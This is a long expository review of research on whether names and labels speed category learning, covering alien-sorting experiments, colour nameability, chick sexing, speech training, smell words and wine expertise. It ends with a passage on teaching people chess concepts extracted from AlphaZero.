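In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked people to imagine exploring another planet and learning which aliens to approach and which to avoid. One category of aliens had flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, and the other had rounder bases and smoother heads. On each trial, one of 16 aliens appeared with an explorer next to it. The participant pressed a key to move the explorer towards or away from the alien, then heard a bell if the choice was correct or a buzz if it was wrong.

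For some participants, a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", then appeared beside the alien. The word was redundant, because the bell or buzz had already revealed the category. Everyone did nine blocks of 16 trials and saw the aliens for the same length of time, but people who saw the words learned faster.

A second experiment added two groups. One heard the names instead of reading them, and the other saw each alien move up or down to show which side of the planet it lived on. The movement indicated the category as reliably as a name did, but it did not speed up learning. This suggests that the benefit came from the words, not just from having an extra cue.

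The instructions may also have contributed. According to *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025), people in the label group were told to pay careful attention to the names, which previous visitors had found useful. People in the location group were told that some aliens lived on one side of the planet and some on the other, which gave them less reason to concentrate.

Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) repeated the second experiment online with the same aliens and names. They report in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* that people who received names did not learn faster. The 2025 analysis covers 76 adults, with 19 in each group:

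| Group | Average accuracy compared with people who got no extra cue |
|---|---|
| Heard the names | 4.6 percentage points higher |
| Saw where each alien lived | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Read the names | 3.9 percentage points lower |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. When Kaicher combined the two groups that received names and compared them with the other two, the groups with names had an advantage of about 1.5 percentage points. A difference at least that large would arise about 30% of the time if names had no effect (p = .30).

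But the groups were small. Kaicher matched the size of the original study after calculating that 32 people in total would be enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate it, though, and a smaller effect would be easy to miss with 19 people per group. Kaicher's participants were also 22 to 78 years old, with an average age of about 44, while the original participants were students aged 18 to 24. Kaicher's participants were less accurate overall, but adjusting for age did not bring back the advantage of names.

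The analysis also wrongly treated each person's nine block scores as though they came from nine different people. Someone who does well in one block will probably do well in the next, so treating the scores as independent makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. For example, people who heard the names scored 8.5 points higher than people who read them, but the evidence for that difference is weaker than the analysis suggests.

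The same mistake, ignoring which scores belong to whom, makes differences in the speed of learning harder to detect. To see whether one group improves faster, researchers need to compare each person's later scores with their own earlier ones. Otherwise, the large differences in ability between people can hide a real difference in improvement. Since the original claim was about speed, the replication doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it makes a large and dependable one less likely.

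### Tasks in which names speed up learning

Other experiments have also used redundant names but given people different things to sort. *When do labels facilitate category learning in adults?* (Althaus, 2020) used patterns whose stripes varied in width and direction. The 128 participants learned categories that were easy, moderately hard or difficult to tell apart. People who heard names improved faster than people who heard only feedback sounds, and the benefit was similar at all three levels of difficulty.

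Mertens and Colunga (2024), in *Labels aid in the more difficult of two category learning tasks*, found that labels helped in only one of two tasks. They had 96 students sort aliens that differed only in a striped patch that served as an eye, half by the direction of the stripes and half by their spacing. Labels sped up learning for direction but not for spacing, which was easier to learn. People may do so well on an easy task without labels that there is little room for improvement.

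Mertens and Colunga excluded 35 students who were not reliably better than chance in the last block, including half of those who had to sort by direction. If names affect who succeeds, leaving out the people who failed can distort the comparison. But the pattern was the same under a looser rule that excluded only 16 people, so this distortion is less likely to explain the result.

*Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning* (Mertens, Colunga and Kim, 2025) describes a follow-up with 41 students that used only the harder task. Again, students who heard names improved faster, although the two groups did not differ reliably in any single block. Between rounds of training, the students judged whether two aliens were identical. Those who had heard names noticed 80% of differences that crossed the category boundary and 76% of equally large differences within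 a category. The other students noticed 79% of both.

The names may therefore have produced some categorical perception. But in the clearest brain recordings, the groups differed only about half a second after the alien appeared, which is late for basic visual processing. *Language and cognition revisited* likewise reports that labels changed later stages of processing but not the early encoding of what people saw or heard. Names may help people categorize things more than they change how things look.

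People can memorise sixteen aliens, so *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination* (Scott, Foley and Bozic, 2025) used a new alien on each of 180 training trials. Among the 100 adults tested, those who heard names during training were not reliably more accurate on average, but they gave correct answers faster. Afterwards, participants saw one alien and chose which of two others belonged to the same category. Those who had learned names were more accurate, particularly if they also heard the first alien's name during the test. But hearing the name tells people which category to look for, so some of this advantage may come from that information.

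When names help, they mostly help people learn faster. Mertens and colleagues note that people who learn without names usually reach the same accuracy in the end. Grandison's trainees learned to divide green into two categories without being taught names, although they could have invented their own. A teacher can therefore expect a name to reduce the practice students need somewhat, but probably not to let them learn a category they otherwise couldn't.

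### When a name points the wrong way

Names can also slow learning. *Words can slow down category learning* (Brojde, Porter and Colunga, 2011) reports that names made it harder to learn categories that differed in texture or brightness. When people could sort the objects by either shape or hue, those who received names attended to shape. According to Mertens and Colunga, these participants said in interviews afterwards that they had ignored hue.

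Brojde and colleagues attribute this to people's experience with words. Many everyday nouns, such as "cup" and "bowl", distinguish objects by shape. When people hear a new noun for an object, they may therefore look for a difference in shape, which helps only if shape is relevant to the new category.

*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* (Ivanova and Hofer, 2020) builds this idea into a computational model in which a label changes what the learner expects the category to be like before seeing any evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how the same label can help in one task and hurt in another.

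Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that the categories differ in shape or that they differ in texture. Each example doubles the odds in favour of the correct possibility, and the learner becomes confident when the odds reach 16 to 1. Without a label, the learner starts at even odds and needs four examples, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. With a label, the learner starts out thinking that shape is four times as likely as texture:

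| | Examples needed if shape matters | Examples needed if texture matters |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 4 | 4 |
| Label | 2 | 6 |

If shape matters, the learner's odds in favor of shape only need to rise from 4:1 to 16:1, which takes two examples. If texture matters, the first two examples only bring the odds to even, and the learner needs four more to reach 16:1 in favor of texture.

Ivanova and Hofer designed their model to explain known results, so its fit to those results is limited support for it. Mertens and Colunga's experiments with stripes provide a separate check. Their aliens all had the same shape, so a name could not draw attention to an irrelevant difference in shape. Names did no harm in either task, as the account would predict.

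Learning names for categories does not seem to make it harder to sort things differently later. In *How words anchor categorization*, Tolins and Colunga (2014) changed the task after people had learned it. When people had to attend to a different property, those who had learned names relearned no faster or slower than those who had not. But they recovered faster when the categories stayed the same and the correct responses were reversed, perhaps because they thought of each category as a unit that they could attach a new response to.

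Young children may find names distracting. In *The Effect of Labels on Children's Category Learning*, Best, Robinson and Sloutsky (2011) taught four-year-olds to feed two kinds of cartoon flower to two creatures. Children who saw the flowers in silence improved from 48% correct in the first half to 63% in the second, while children who heard names did not reliably improve. The researchers suggest that listening to the words interfered with looking at the flowers. The evidence is weak, with only ten children in each group, but it suggests a teacher might do better to let a learner look first and give the name afterwards.

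### Naming the features of a category

"Leebish" names a whole category without describing it. Words for the features that distinguish one category from another might help a learner more. The rule "the red ones belong in A" is easy to consider, but a rule about a colour between pink and grey is harder to put into words and keep in mind.

Scott and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Lupyan and Daniel Casasanto in 2015, in which people sorted pointy and smooth aliens with the help of real words, such as "pointy", or made-up ones, such as "crelch". The made-up words helped as much as the real ones when their sound suited the aliens' shape. When the researchers swapped the made-up words, so that "crelch" referred to the smooth aliens, the advantage disappeared. A category name may therefore help partly because it suggests what to look for.

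In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Zettersten and Lupyan tested the effect of feature names more directly in seven experiments. In the first, people sorted three-coloured circles into box A or box B. One colour always indicated the correct box, and the other two were less reliable clues. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name in English, such as blue and orange, and the other half saw colours that are hard to name, such as a brownish yellow and a pinkish grey. The rule was equally simple for both groups, and neither group was taught new words.

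To choose the colours, Zettersten and Lupyan used an online survey in which more than 130,000 people had typed names for colours. They measured nameability with Simpson's diversity index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen answers are the same:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *nᵢ* is the number of times people gave a particular name. If six out of ten people call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", D is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47. If the other four people instead all give different names, D falls to 30/90, or about 0.33, even though "red" is just as popular. In the first experiment, at least 80% of people gave the most common name for the easy colours, and no more than 10% did for the hard ones.

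The table gives average accuracy during training. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by a standard deviation.

| Features | People | Easy to name | Hard to name | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | 84.0% | 67.7% | 1.01 |
| Colours, with a different predictive pair | 50 | 82.7% | 75.0% | 0.62 |
| The same colours, everyone sees both kinds | 39 | 76.3% | 61.9% | 0.95 |
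| New colours, everyone sees both kinds | 39 | 77.6% | 65.5% | 0.93 |
| Irregular shapes | 48 | 85.9% | 68.3% | 1.12 |
| Irregular shapes, better matched | 120 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 0.93 |
| The same shapes, upright or rotated | 119 | 72.2% | 64.4% | 0.46 |

In the two experiments where everyone saw both kinds of colour, *d* is based on how much the difference varied from person to person, so those two values are not directly comparable with the others.

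Easy names also reduced the number of people who failed. In the first two experiments, 18 of the 100 participants scored below 75% in the last block, and 16 of those 18 had seen hard-to-name colours. In the experiments with irregular shapes, people who saw the easy-to-name ones were more likely to describe a rule about individual features, such as where "the one with the bear" goes. This fits the idea that names make it easier to think of a rule and test it.

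Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues (2023), in *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults*, turned the task into a game in which people fed coloured "snacks" to aliens. Ninety students did much better with colours that were easy to name (*d* = 1.06). Ninety-seven children aged four to six also did better with these colours, but by a smaller margin (*d* = 0.57, based on the last block of training). Children who knew more of the words for the hard-to-name colours did better with those colours. This fits the researchers' account, but nobody assigned children at random to learn the words.

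Most of the experiments with adults lasted only a few minutes, and in five of the seven in the table each person had 24 trials. They show that people find a rule sooner when they have words for its parts, but they were too short to show whether the difference would remain after thousands of trials like those in Grandison's training.

### Nameability, visibility and familiarity

Colours that are easy to name may also be easier to tell apart. In the first experiment, the two colours that identified the boxes differed more when they were easy to name. For the second experiment, Zettersten and Lupyan therefore used red and brown, which are easy to name but more alike than the hard-to-name pair. People still learned faster with red and brown, although the estimated effect was smaller.

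For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose new colours so that every easy-to-name pair was about as similar as the matching hard-to-name pair, or more similar. They also asked another group of people to judge as quickly as possible whether two colours were the same. People took an average of 528 milliseconds to tell different colours apart, whether the pair was easy or hard to name, yet nameability still had a large effect on learning. The visibility of the difference between colours also affected learning, but it did not explain the effect of nameability.

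The last experiment used tangrams, figures made from simple geometric pieces. One upright figure looks like a duck, and 36% of people called it that. After the researchers rotated it, no more than 9% agreed on any name. Rotation doesn't change a figure's complexity or the angles between its parts, so this experiment controls best for differences in shape. It also produced the smallest effect, perhaps partly because even the upright figures were fairly hard to name.

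However, rotation changes how familiar a figure looks, since people seldom see ducks on their sides. An upright duck may also be easier to remember because it brings to mind a real animal, whether or not the learner thinks of the word "duck". Zettersten and Lupyan propose treating familiarity as how often people have encountered something, but acknowledge that this is difficult to measure for colours, since the same light can look different in different surroundings.

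These experiments are strong evidence that visibility doesn't fully explain the difference, but weaker evidence that the names themselves cause it. Researchers could separate the effect of names from that of familiarity by giving everyone equal experience with hard-to-name features, teaching a randomly chosen half names for those features, and then having everyone learn a category based on them. Naming the features doesn't always help. Fotiadis (2017) lists a 2016 paper, written with Protopapas, that reported no effect of verbal labels for shapes on Type II problems, in which people must combine two features.

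If a distinction has no name but the features it depends on do, a teacher can describe those features from the start. But describing something in words, even accurately, can sometimes make people worse at recognising it.

### Labels and the feeling of understanding

A name can also make people feel that they understand something better, even if they learn nothing new from it. In a play by Molière, examiners are delighted when a medical candidate explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means the power to make people sleep.

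Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, tested whether people find an explanation more satisfying when it names a condition. Participants judged explanations that attributed a person's behaviour to some tendency or condition. The explanations were equivalent except that only some named the condition, and participants found those more satisfying. A third experiment suggested that this is because a name leads people to assume that the condition has an underlying cause and that this cause produced the behaviour.

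That assumption is often sensible. When a doctor tells a patient the name of a disease, other people have usually studied the disease, and the patient can use the name to look up what they found. But the name of a newly identified pattern may refer only to the pattern itself. People who assume it refers to a known cause will think they know more than they do.

In *Community Appeal*, Hemmatian and Sloman (2018) found that participants preferred explanations whose labels were in common use, even when the labels gave them no useful information about what they were trying to explain. This suggests that a new name could come to seem more explanatory as more people adopt it, even if no one learns more about what it refers to.

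Faster learning and a stronger feeling of understanding are separate effects. The experiments with aliens and colours measured how quickly and accurately people sorted things, while these two studies measured what people thought of explanations. Neither kind shows whether learners who feel satisfied with a name stop practising too soon. To find out, researchers could teach two groups the same distinction, tell only one group its name, and let people decide when to stop training. They could then ask everyone how well they understood the distinction and test them on new examples. If the group with the name felt more confident but sorted the new examples no better, the name would have increased only their confidence.

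## How experts learn to see what novices miss

Researchers invented most of the categories in the laboratory experiments. Some people, though, make a living from real distinctions that outsiders can't see. These experts often have years of practice, but that doesn't prove the distinctions take years to learn. In one well-known case, beginners improved greatly after a minute of reading.

### Sexing day-old chicks

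Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them before paying for their feed, but a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, Japanese specialists found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent, the opening under its tail. Chick sexers call this bump the bead.

The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a published set of photographs of chicks' genital beads on and off for almost twenty years without working out how to tell males from females. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe how they learned the difference from Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Carlson squeezed each chick to expose the bead and judged its sex after looking for about half a second. The researchers asked him to circle the important area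 in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it identified the sex.

A bulge is recognizable from almost any angle, but its apparent size changes with the viewpoint. People are also better at noticing whether a line is straight or curved than at judging how curved it is. The contrast was therefore easy to use, but only for someone who knew which part of a complicated picture to examine.

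To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and staff at two universities to sort 18 of the photographs into males and females. Those at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a page of illustrated instructions, which told them to find two large lobes near the bottom of each picture and look at the swelling between or just above the ends of the lobes. The swelling would look round and full in a male, like a ball or a watermelon, and flat or pointed in a female, like an upside-down pine tree. People at Buffalo received no instructions. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a different order, without being told which answers were right. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience sorted the same pictures once.

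| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

After receiving the instructions, the novices also had trouble with largely the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is good evidence that the professionals relied on the shape of the bead, or on something closely related to it.

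This result doesn't mean the novices had become better sexers than the professionals. The photographer had chosen the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals made no mistakes on the most common types. If each type had appeared as often as it does in ordinary flocks, the expected scores would have been about 90% for the instructed novices and 84% for the professionals. Photographs can also mislead. All five professionals mistook one female for a male because her hollow bead looked like a bulge in the photograph. With a live chick, they could have varied the pressure and watched the bead change shape.

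The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the instructions. The researchers assigned people to groups by university rather than at random, although the groups started with similar scores. They also tested the rule on the same photographs they had used to work it out. Some sexers independently described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which suggests that the rule applies to other chicks, but a test with new birds would have been more convincing.

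On the job, sexers must also handle the birds correctly and work much faster. The professionals estimated that they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4% at about 960 birds an hour. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer would lose 80 cents on every 100 chicks at 95% accuracy (95 − 5 × 35 = −80) but earn about 78 cents at 99.4%.

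Much of the later learning was about rare types in which the bead's shape is hard to make out. Sexers said they learned these one by one, and estimated that there were anywhere from 45 for each sex to more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of labelled photographs would speed this up, since beginners could compare similar types without waiting for examples to hatch, but they did not test the idea.

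### Experts who cannot explain their decisions

Some chicken sexers say they don't know how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Such reports have interested philosophers because the sexer seems to know something without being able to justify it.

Horsey argues that experts rely on particular features even when they are unaware of doing so. His main evidence comes from reading. Skilled readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, yet when researchers ask them whether "rows" is a flower, they often say yes. They have evidently used the letters to work out the word's sound. Reading is only an analogy for chick sexing, but sexers and instructed novices make similar mistakes, which also suggests that sexers rely on particular features.

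An expert who can't explain a skill may still be able to show where to look. The sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had trained on live birds while experts checked their answers, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. The researchers drew one by asking Carlson to mark the photographs and comparing the marked areas in males and females. Britain had no such shortcut in 1940, when it urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Enthusiasts could do it but didn't know how they had learned, so the new training centres had to develop their methods largely by trial and error.

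Experts' overall impressions also need checking. Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the general look that lets them identify a bird too far away to see in detail. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird with a jizz nobody recognised. When the bird came closer, it turned out to be a common species that had lost its tail.

### Learning to hear "r" and "l"

Instructions help less when people can't detect the difference even after they know where it is, as with the Japanese adults who have trouble telling "rock" from "lock". In an early attempt at training, Japanese speakers judged whether two computer-generated sounds, taken from a series that ran from one word to the other, were the same, and immediately learned whether they were right. According to *High or low?*, a paper on speech training for adults and children, they improved with those sounds and with a similar series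 from "rake" to "lake", but not with natural recordings of such words, which are closer to the speech they would hear outside the laboratory.

A later experiment used natural recordings of six speakers, with "r" and "l" in a range of positions. *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* reports that Japanese learners could apply what they had learned to new speakers and new words. Variety may explain the difference, because a learner who hears only one voice can't tell which details belong to the consonant and which to the speaker. But this experiment also replaced artificial speech with natural speech, so comparing it with the earlier one doesn't show which change mattered. Later experiments that directly compared several voices with one have had mixed results.

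Speech training can have lasting effects. In *High variability phonetic training in adaptive adverse conditions*, Malaysian speakers of several languages practised English sounds under difficult listening conditions for one hour in total. Six months later, they did about as well as right after training. Most of the lasting benefit was for the vowels in words like "bet" and "bat", and the training also helped with voices they had not heard in training. These learners already knew some English and presumably kept hearing it, which may have helped them retain what they had learned.

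Learners can also score better while still using the wrong strategy. *Shifting Perceptual Weights in L2 Vowel Identification after Training* describes Chinese listeners who either practised identifying English vowels or watched videos in English. Both groups improved and kept the improvement for three months, but only those who practised came to rely less on how long a vowel lasted and more on its sound quality. English speakers tend to hold the vowel in "sheep" longer than the one in "ship", so a learner who listens for length will often be right. A teacher could detect this by testing learners with a drawn-out "ship" and a clipped "sheep".

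### Training with similar cases

*The training and transfer of real-world perceptual expertise* (2005) tested whether learning to classify birds by species helps people tell them apart more than just looking at them does. People studied ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird. They learned one family by species, such as "eastern screech owl", and the other only by family, such as "owl", with the same number of training trials for each. Before and after training, they judged whether two birds belonged to the same species.

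Learning birds by species helped more when people had to judge new pictures, even of species they had not studied. People therefore benefited from having to tell similar birds apart, beyond just seeing many of them. But the birds learned by species also had ten names instead of one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the finer distinctions.

The laboratory experiments and these trials give teachers some idea of how to arrange practice. Learners need varied examples to recognise new ones, but variety can make the early stages harder. Close comparisons help them find the relevant difference.

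Training should probably get harder as learners improve, as it did for the Japanese listeners who started with exaggerated sounds. The Malaysian study found some evidence that the benefits lasted better when the difficulty of the listening conditions adapted to the learner than when it stayed constant.

Feedback has to be reliable as well as timely. When chick sexers disagreed about a bird's sex, they cut it open and examined its sex organs to settle the question. Without such a check, a beginner can learn only to match the teacher's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

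The evidence on spacing is weaker. Grandison's trainees improved most between the first day and the second, which could mean that a night's rest helped. But they all had the same schedule, so nobody knows how they would have done with the same amount of practice in a single day.

### Words for smells

Chick sexers need few words because each chick is either male or female. People who judge smells for a living must describe them to others, and English makes this hard. English speakers correctly name only about half of familiar smells such as coffee and peanut butter. They usually describe a smell by its source, saying for example that something smells like a banana. In 1916 the German physiologist Hans Henning declared that nobody could pick out a quality shared by different smells, the way people pick out the whiteness of jasmine and milk.

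The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforests of the Malay Peninsula, routinely name smells, and their language has about a dozen basic words for them. *Ltpɨt* describes the smell of various flowers, ripe fruit, soap and the bearcat, a forest mammal. Another word refers to a bloody smell that attracts tigers, such as that of squirrel blood or crushed head lice.

*Odors are expressible in language* (Majid and Burenhult, 2014) compares how ten Jahai men and ten English-speaking men in Texas named 12 smells and 80 colours. The Jahai agreed on names for smells as much as on names for colours, while the Texans agreed far less on smells. The Jahai used about five letters on average to describe a smell, and the Texans used 66. One Texan who smelled cinnamon struggled to name it and settled on a brand of chewing gum. The Jahai agreed more about the smells even though the Texans were more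 familiar with them.

The difference held up in a larger experiment. Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, gave 37 smells to 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers. The Jahai took about 2 seconds to answer and the Dutch more than 13. In total, the Jahai gave 22 different answers and the Dutch gave 707. Part of the Jahai speakers' agreement may be due to chance, since people choosing among a dozen words will sometimes pick the same one.

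These results refute Henning's claim about human ability, but they concern naming. Neither experiment asked people to tell two similar smells apart or to recognise one later. The 2018 study also recorded facial expressions, and the two groups had the same initial reactions to the smells. That suggests they found the same smells pleasant or unpleasant, but not that they perceived them identically. Smell also plays a large part in Jahai foraging, medicine and ritual, so practice may contribute as much to their fluency as vocabulary does.

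Training experiments have tried to isolate the effect of names for smells. People learned categories of smells better when made-up names usually matched the categories than when they rarely did. But names that rarely match may mislead people, so this doesn't show that good names are better than none. When researchers added a group that heard no names, the groups that heard names did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

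### What wine experts gain from their vocabulary

Wine experts learn a specialised vocabulary as adults, in a culture that otherwise has few words for smells. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal* (Croijmans and Majid, 2016) compared 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices. Everyone described five red wines, five coffees, ten everyday smells and some basic tastes.

Wine experts agreed slightly more than novices did about the smell of wine. Two randomly chosen experts had about a 9% chance of giving the same first description, compared with 3% for two novices. The advantage disappeared when the researchers counted everything people said about a wine, not only their first answer. Neither group of experts was better than the novices at identifying everyday smells.

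Agreement can be a poor measure of skill, as the results for coffee show. Coffee experts agreed less than wine experts about the flavour of the coffees. But the wine experts and novices called nearly all the coffees bitter or sour, words that are easy to agree on because they fit almost any coffee, but that don't help anyone tell one from another. The coffee experts mentioned chocolate, berries or herbs and gave each coffee a distinct description. Some of these closely matched descriptions by other specialists who had known which coffee they were tasting.

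Experts' words may also contribute little to their memory. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) tested 24 experts and 24 novices, half of whom named the smells they had to remember. The experts were better at remembering wines but not other smells, and those who named smells well did not remember them better. The lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself because the sample was small, but a later study reached the same conclusion using a verbal task that kept people from silently naming what they smelled.

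The experts had presumably used words while learning, even if they no longer needed them to recognise a wine. Ilja Croijmans, who led the research, said in PsyPost's *Wine experts improved odor memory is independent of their ability to name* (2021) that it is hard to imagine training without language. Words could direct a beginner's attention to a flavour and become less important once the taster notices it unaided.

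### When describing something makes it harder to recognise

Describing an experience can impair memory of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, suspected that this happens when people can perceive more than they can describe. They tested 107 adults: 39 who seldom drank red wine, 43 who drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 experts.

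Each person tasted a red wine, then spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. Their score was the rating for the correct wine minus the average rating for the other three. The highest possible score was 6, and someone who couldn't tell the wines apart would score about 0.

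Only the untrained regular drinkers did worse after describing the wine. When they did the crossword instead, they recognised wines about as well as the experts, but they knew much less about wine terms. Describing the wine made no difference to the experts. It may have helped people who seldom drank wine, though that result was not statistically reliable.

Melcher and Schooler think that describing a wine leads people to rely on their words instead of their memory of the taste. This does little harm if the words are good or the memory is poor. Among people who described the wine, scores on a short wine quiz best predicted recognition. Among those who did a crossword instead, the best predictor was how often they drank red wine. The pattern fits their explanation, but it comes from small groups and the first of two rounds. In the second, describing the wine no longer had a reliable effect.

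The evidence for verbal overshadowing is much stronger for faces. In the 1990 experiments, people watched a video of a bank robbery and then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who had first described him were more than 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated this in laboratories in ten countries. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals.

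The first replication put the tasks in a different order from the one the organisers had intended, so they ran a second. Together, the two replications show how much timing matters:

| Order of events after the video | Laboratories | Effect of describing the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Description, 20-minute puzzle, line-up | 31 | 4 percentage points fewer correct choices |
| 20-minute puzzle, description, line-up | 22 | 16 percentage points fewer correct choices |

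In the second replication, people described the robber later but also saw the line-up sooner afterwards, so it is unclear which delay mattered. Describing the robber may also have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. When people who had described him made a mistake, they were less likely to choose an innocent person and more likely to say the robber was absent. He was always in the line-up, so extra caution alone could have reduced correct choices. Line-ups without the robber would help separate the two explanations.

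These experiments tested memory for a single wine or face that people had tasted or seen only briefly, so they don't show that describing examples prevents anyone from learning a category. Still, a teacher who asks beginners to describe a case in detail should be careful about testing their recognition immediately afterwards, especially if the beginners perceive much more than they can yet put into words.

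### Practice or talent

Comparisons between experts and novices can't show how the experts acquired their skill. People who are good at a task may be more likely to take it up, and those who struggle may leave. For example, the ability to taste the bitter substance PROP is largely inherited, and it is more common among wine experts than in the general population. The professional chick sexers had all done the job full-time for at least 18 years, so the sample excluded anyone who had quit early because the work was too hard. Experts have usually also had practice, feedback and instruction in the vocabulary, so it is hard to tell which of these helped.

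One way to address this is to test people before they become experts. Croijmans, Speed and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine*, first compared 66 wine experts with 66 novices. The experts reported imagining the colour, smell and taste of wine more vividly, but not everyday smells. The researchers then followed students on a six-month professional wine course, during which each tasted an estimated 600 to 800 wines. The students reported imagining wine no more vividly than a comparison group before the course, but reported more vivid images afterwards.

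This makes it less likely that the experts had started out with better imaginations. But only 20 of the 32 students completed both surveys, and they had chosen to take the course, so they may have been unusually likely to benefit from it. They also rated their own imaginations, and after six months of studying wine they may have expected to imagine it better. The course combined tasting with theory, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

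Trials in which researchers assign the training avoid many of these problems. The experiments with chicks, speech sounds and birds show that people with no special background can improve quickly, in some cases after a minute of instruction or an hour of practice. They provide less evidence about the final stage of expertise. The chick sexers needed years to go from 95% to over 99% accuracy, and the evidence about how they did it comes from people who chose the job and stayed in it.

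## Teaching people distinctions that a machine found

When a machine finds a distinction, there may be nobody who can already see it and teach it. Researchers must first work out what the model responds to, then choose examples that let people see it. They have tried this with chess positions, slides of tumours, photographs of the retina and police mug shots. In each case people learned or named at least part of what the model had found, but it is harder to tell how much of the model's accuracy they gained.

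### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for ideas that human players don't use and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

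The program uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to explore sequences of moves. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a vector, a second list of the same length. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results. This score is *v* · *z*, where *v* is the vector and *z* is the list of activations.

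To find new vectors, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had explored and rated lower. Suppose AlphaZero prefers a line because it makes the pieces more active. A vector for piece activity should then give the chosen line a higher score at every step. The task is to find the vector that solves this problem:

minimise Σ |*v*ᵢ| such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

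*z*ₜ⁺ are the activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ are those at the same step of the rejected one. If a line is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most of the numbers in the vector to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

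An invented example with only three activations shows how this works:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 2, −1, 1 |

Suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 point more at each step, since otherwise a vector of zeros would work. The smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of 0.5 × 2 = 1 at both steps. The other two activations are higher in the chosen line at one step and lower at the other, so their weights are zero.

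One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, and many vectors fit a single pair of lines. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branched off at later moves. Even so, a vector could represent an idea every player knows, or fit only the position it came from.

The researchers tried to avoid ideas that people already knew, partly by starting from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates the two versions probably emerged late in training and is more likely to be complex.

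Next they checked whether they could teach each concept to another program. For each vector, they collected more positions in which the chosen line scored higher at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

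The last filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out a set of basic patterns in the activations from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced its vector more closely than the same number of patterns from the grandmasters' games did, however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both tests.

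The novelty filter compares games rather than what players know. A grandmaster may know an idea that seldom comes up in play, or that most players reject as too risky. A concept that passes the filter is therefore unusual in human chess, but some players may already know it.

### Four grandmasters

The surviving concepts had no names. Schut and colleagues taught them to the players with puzzles, as chess coaches do, and did not try to describe them. Each puzzle was a position that fitted one of the vectors, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.

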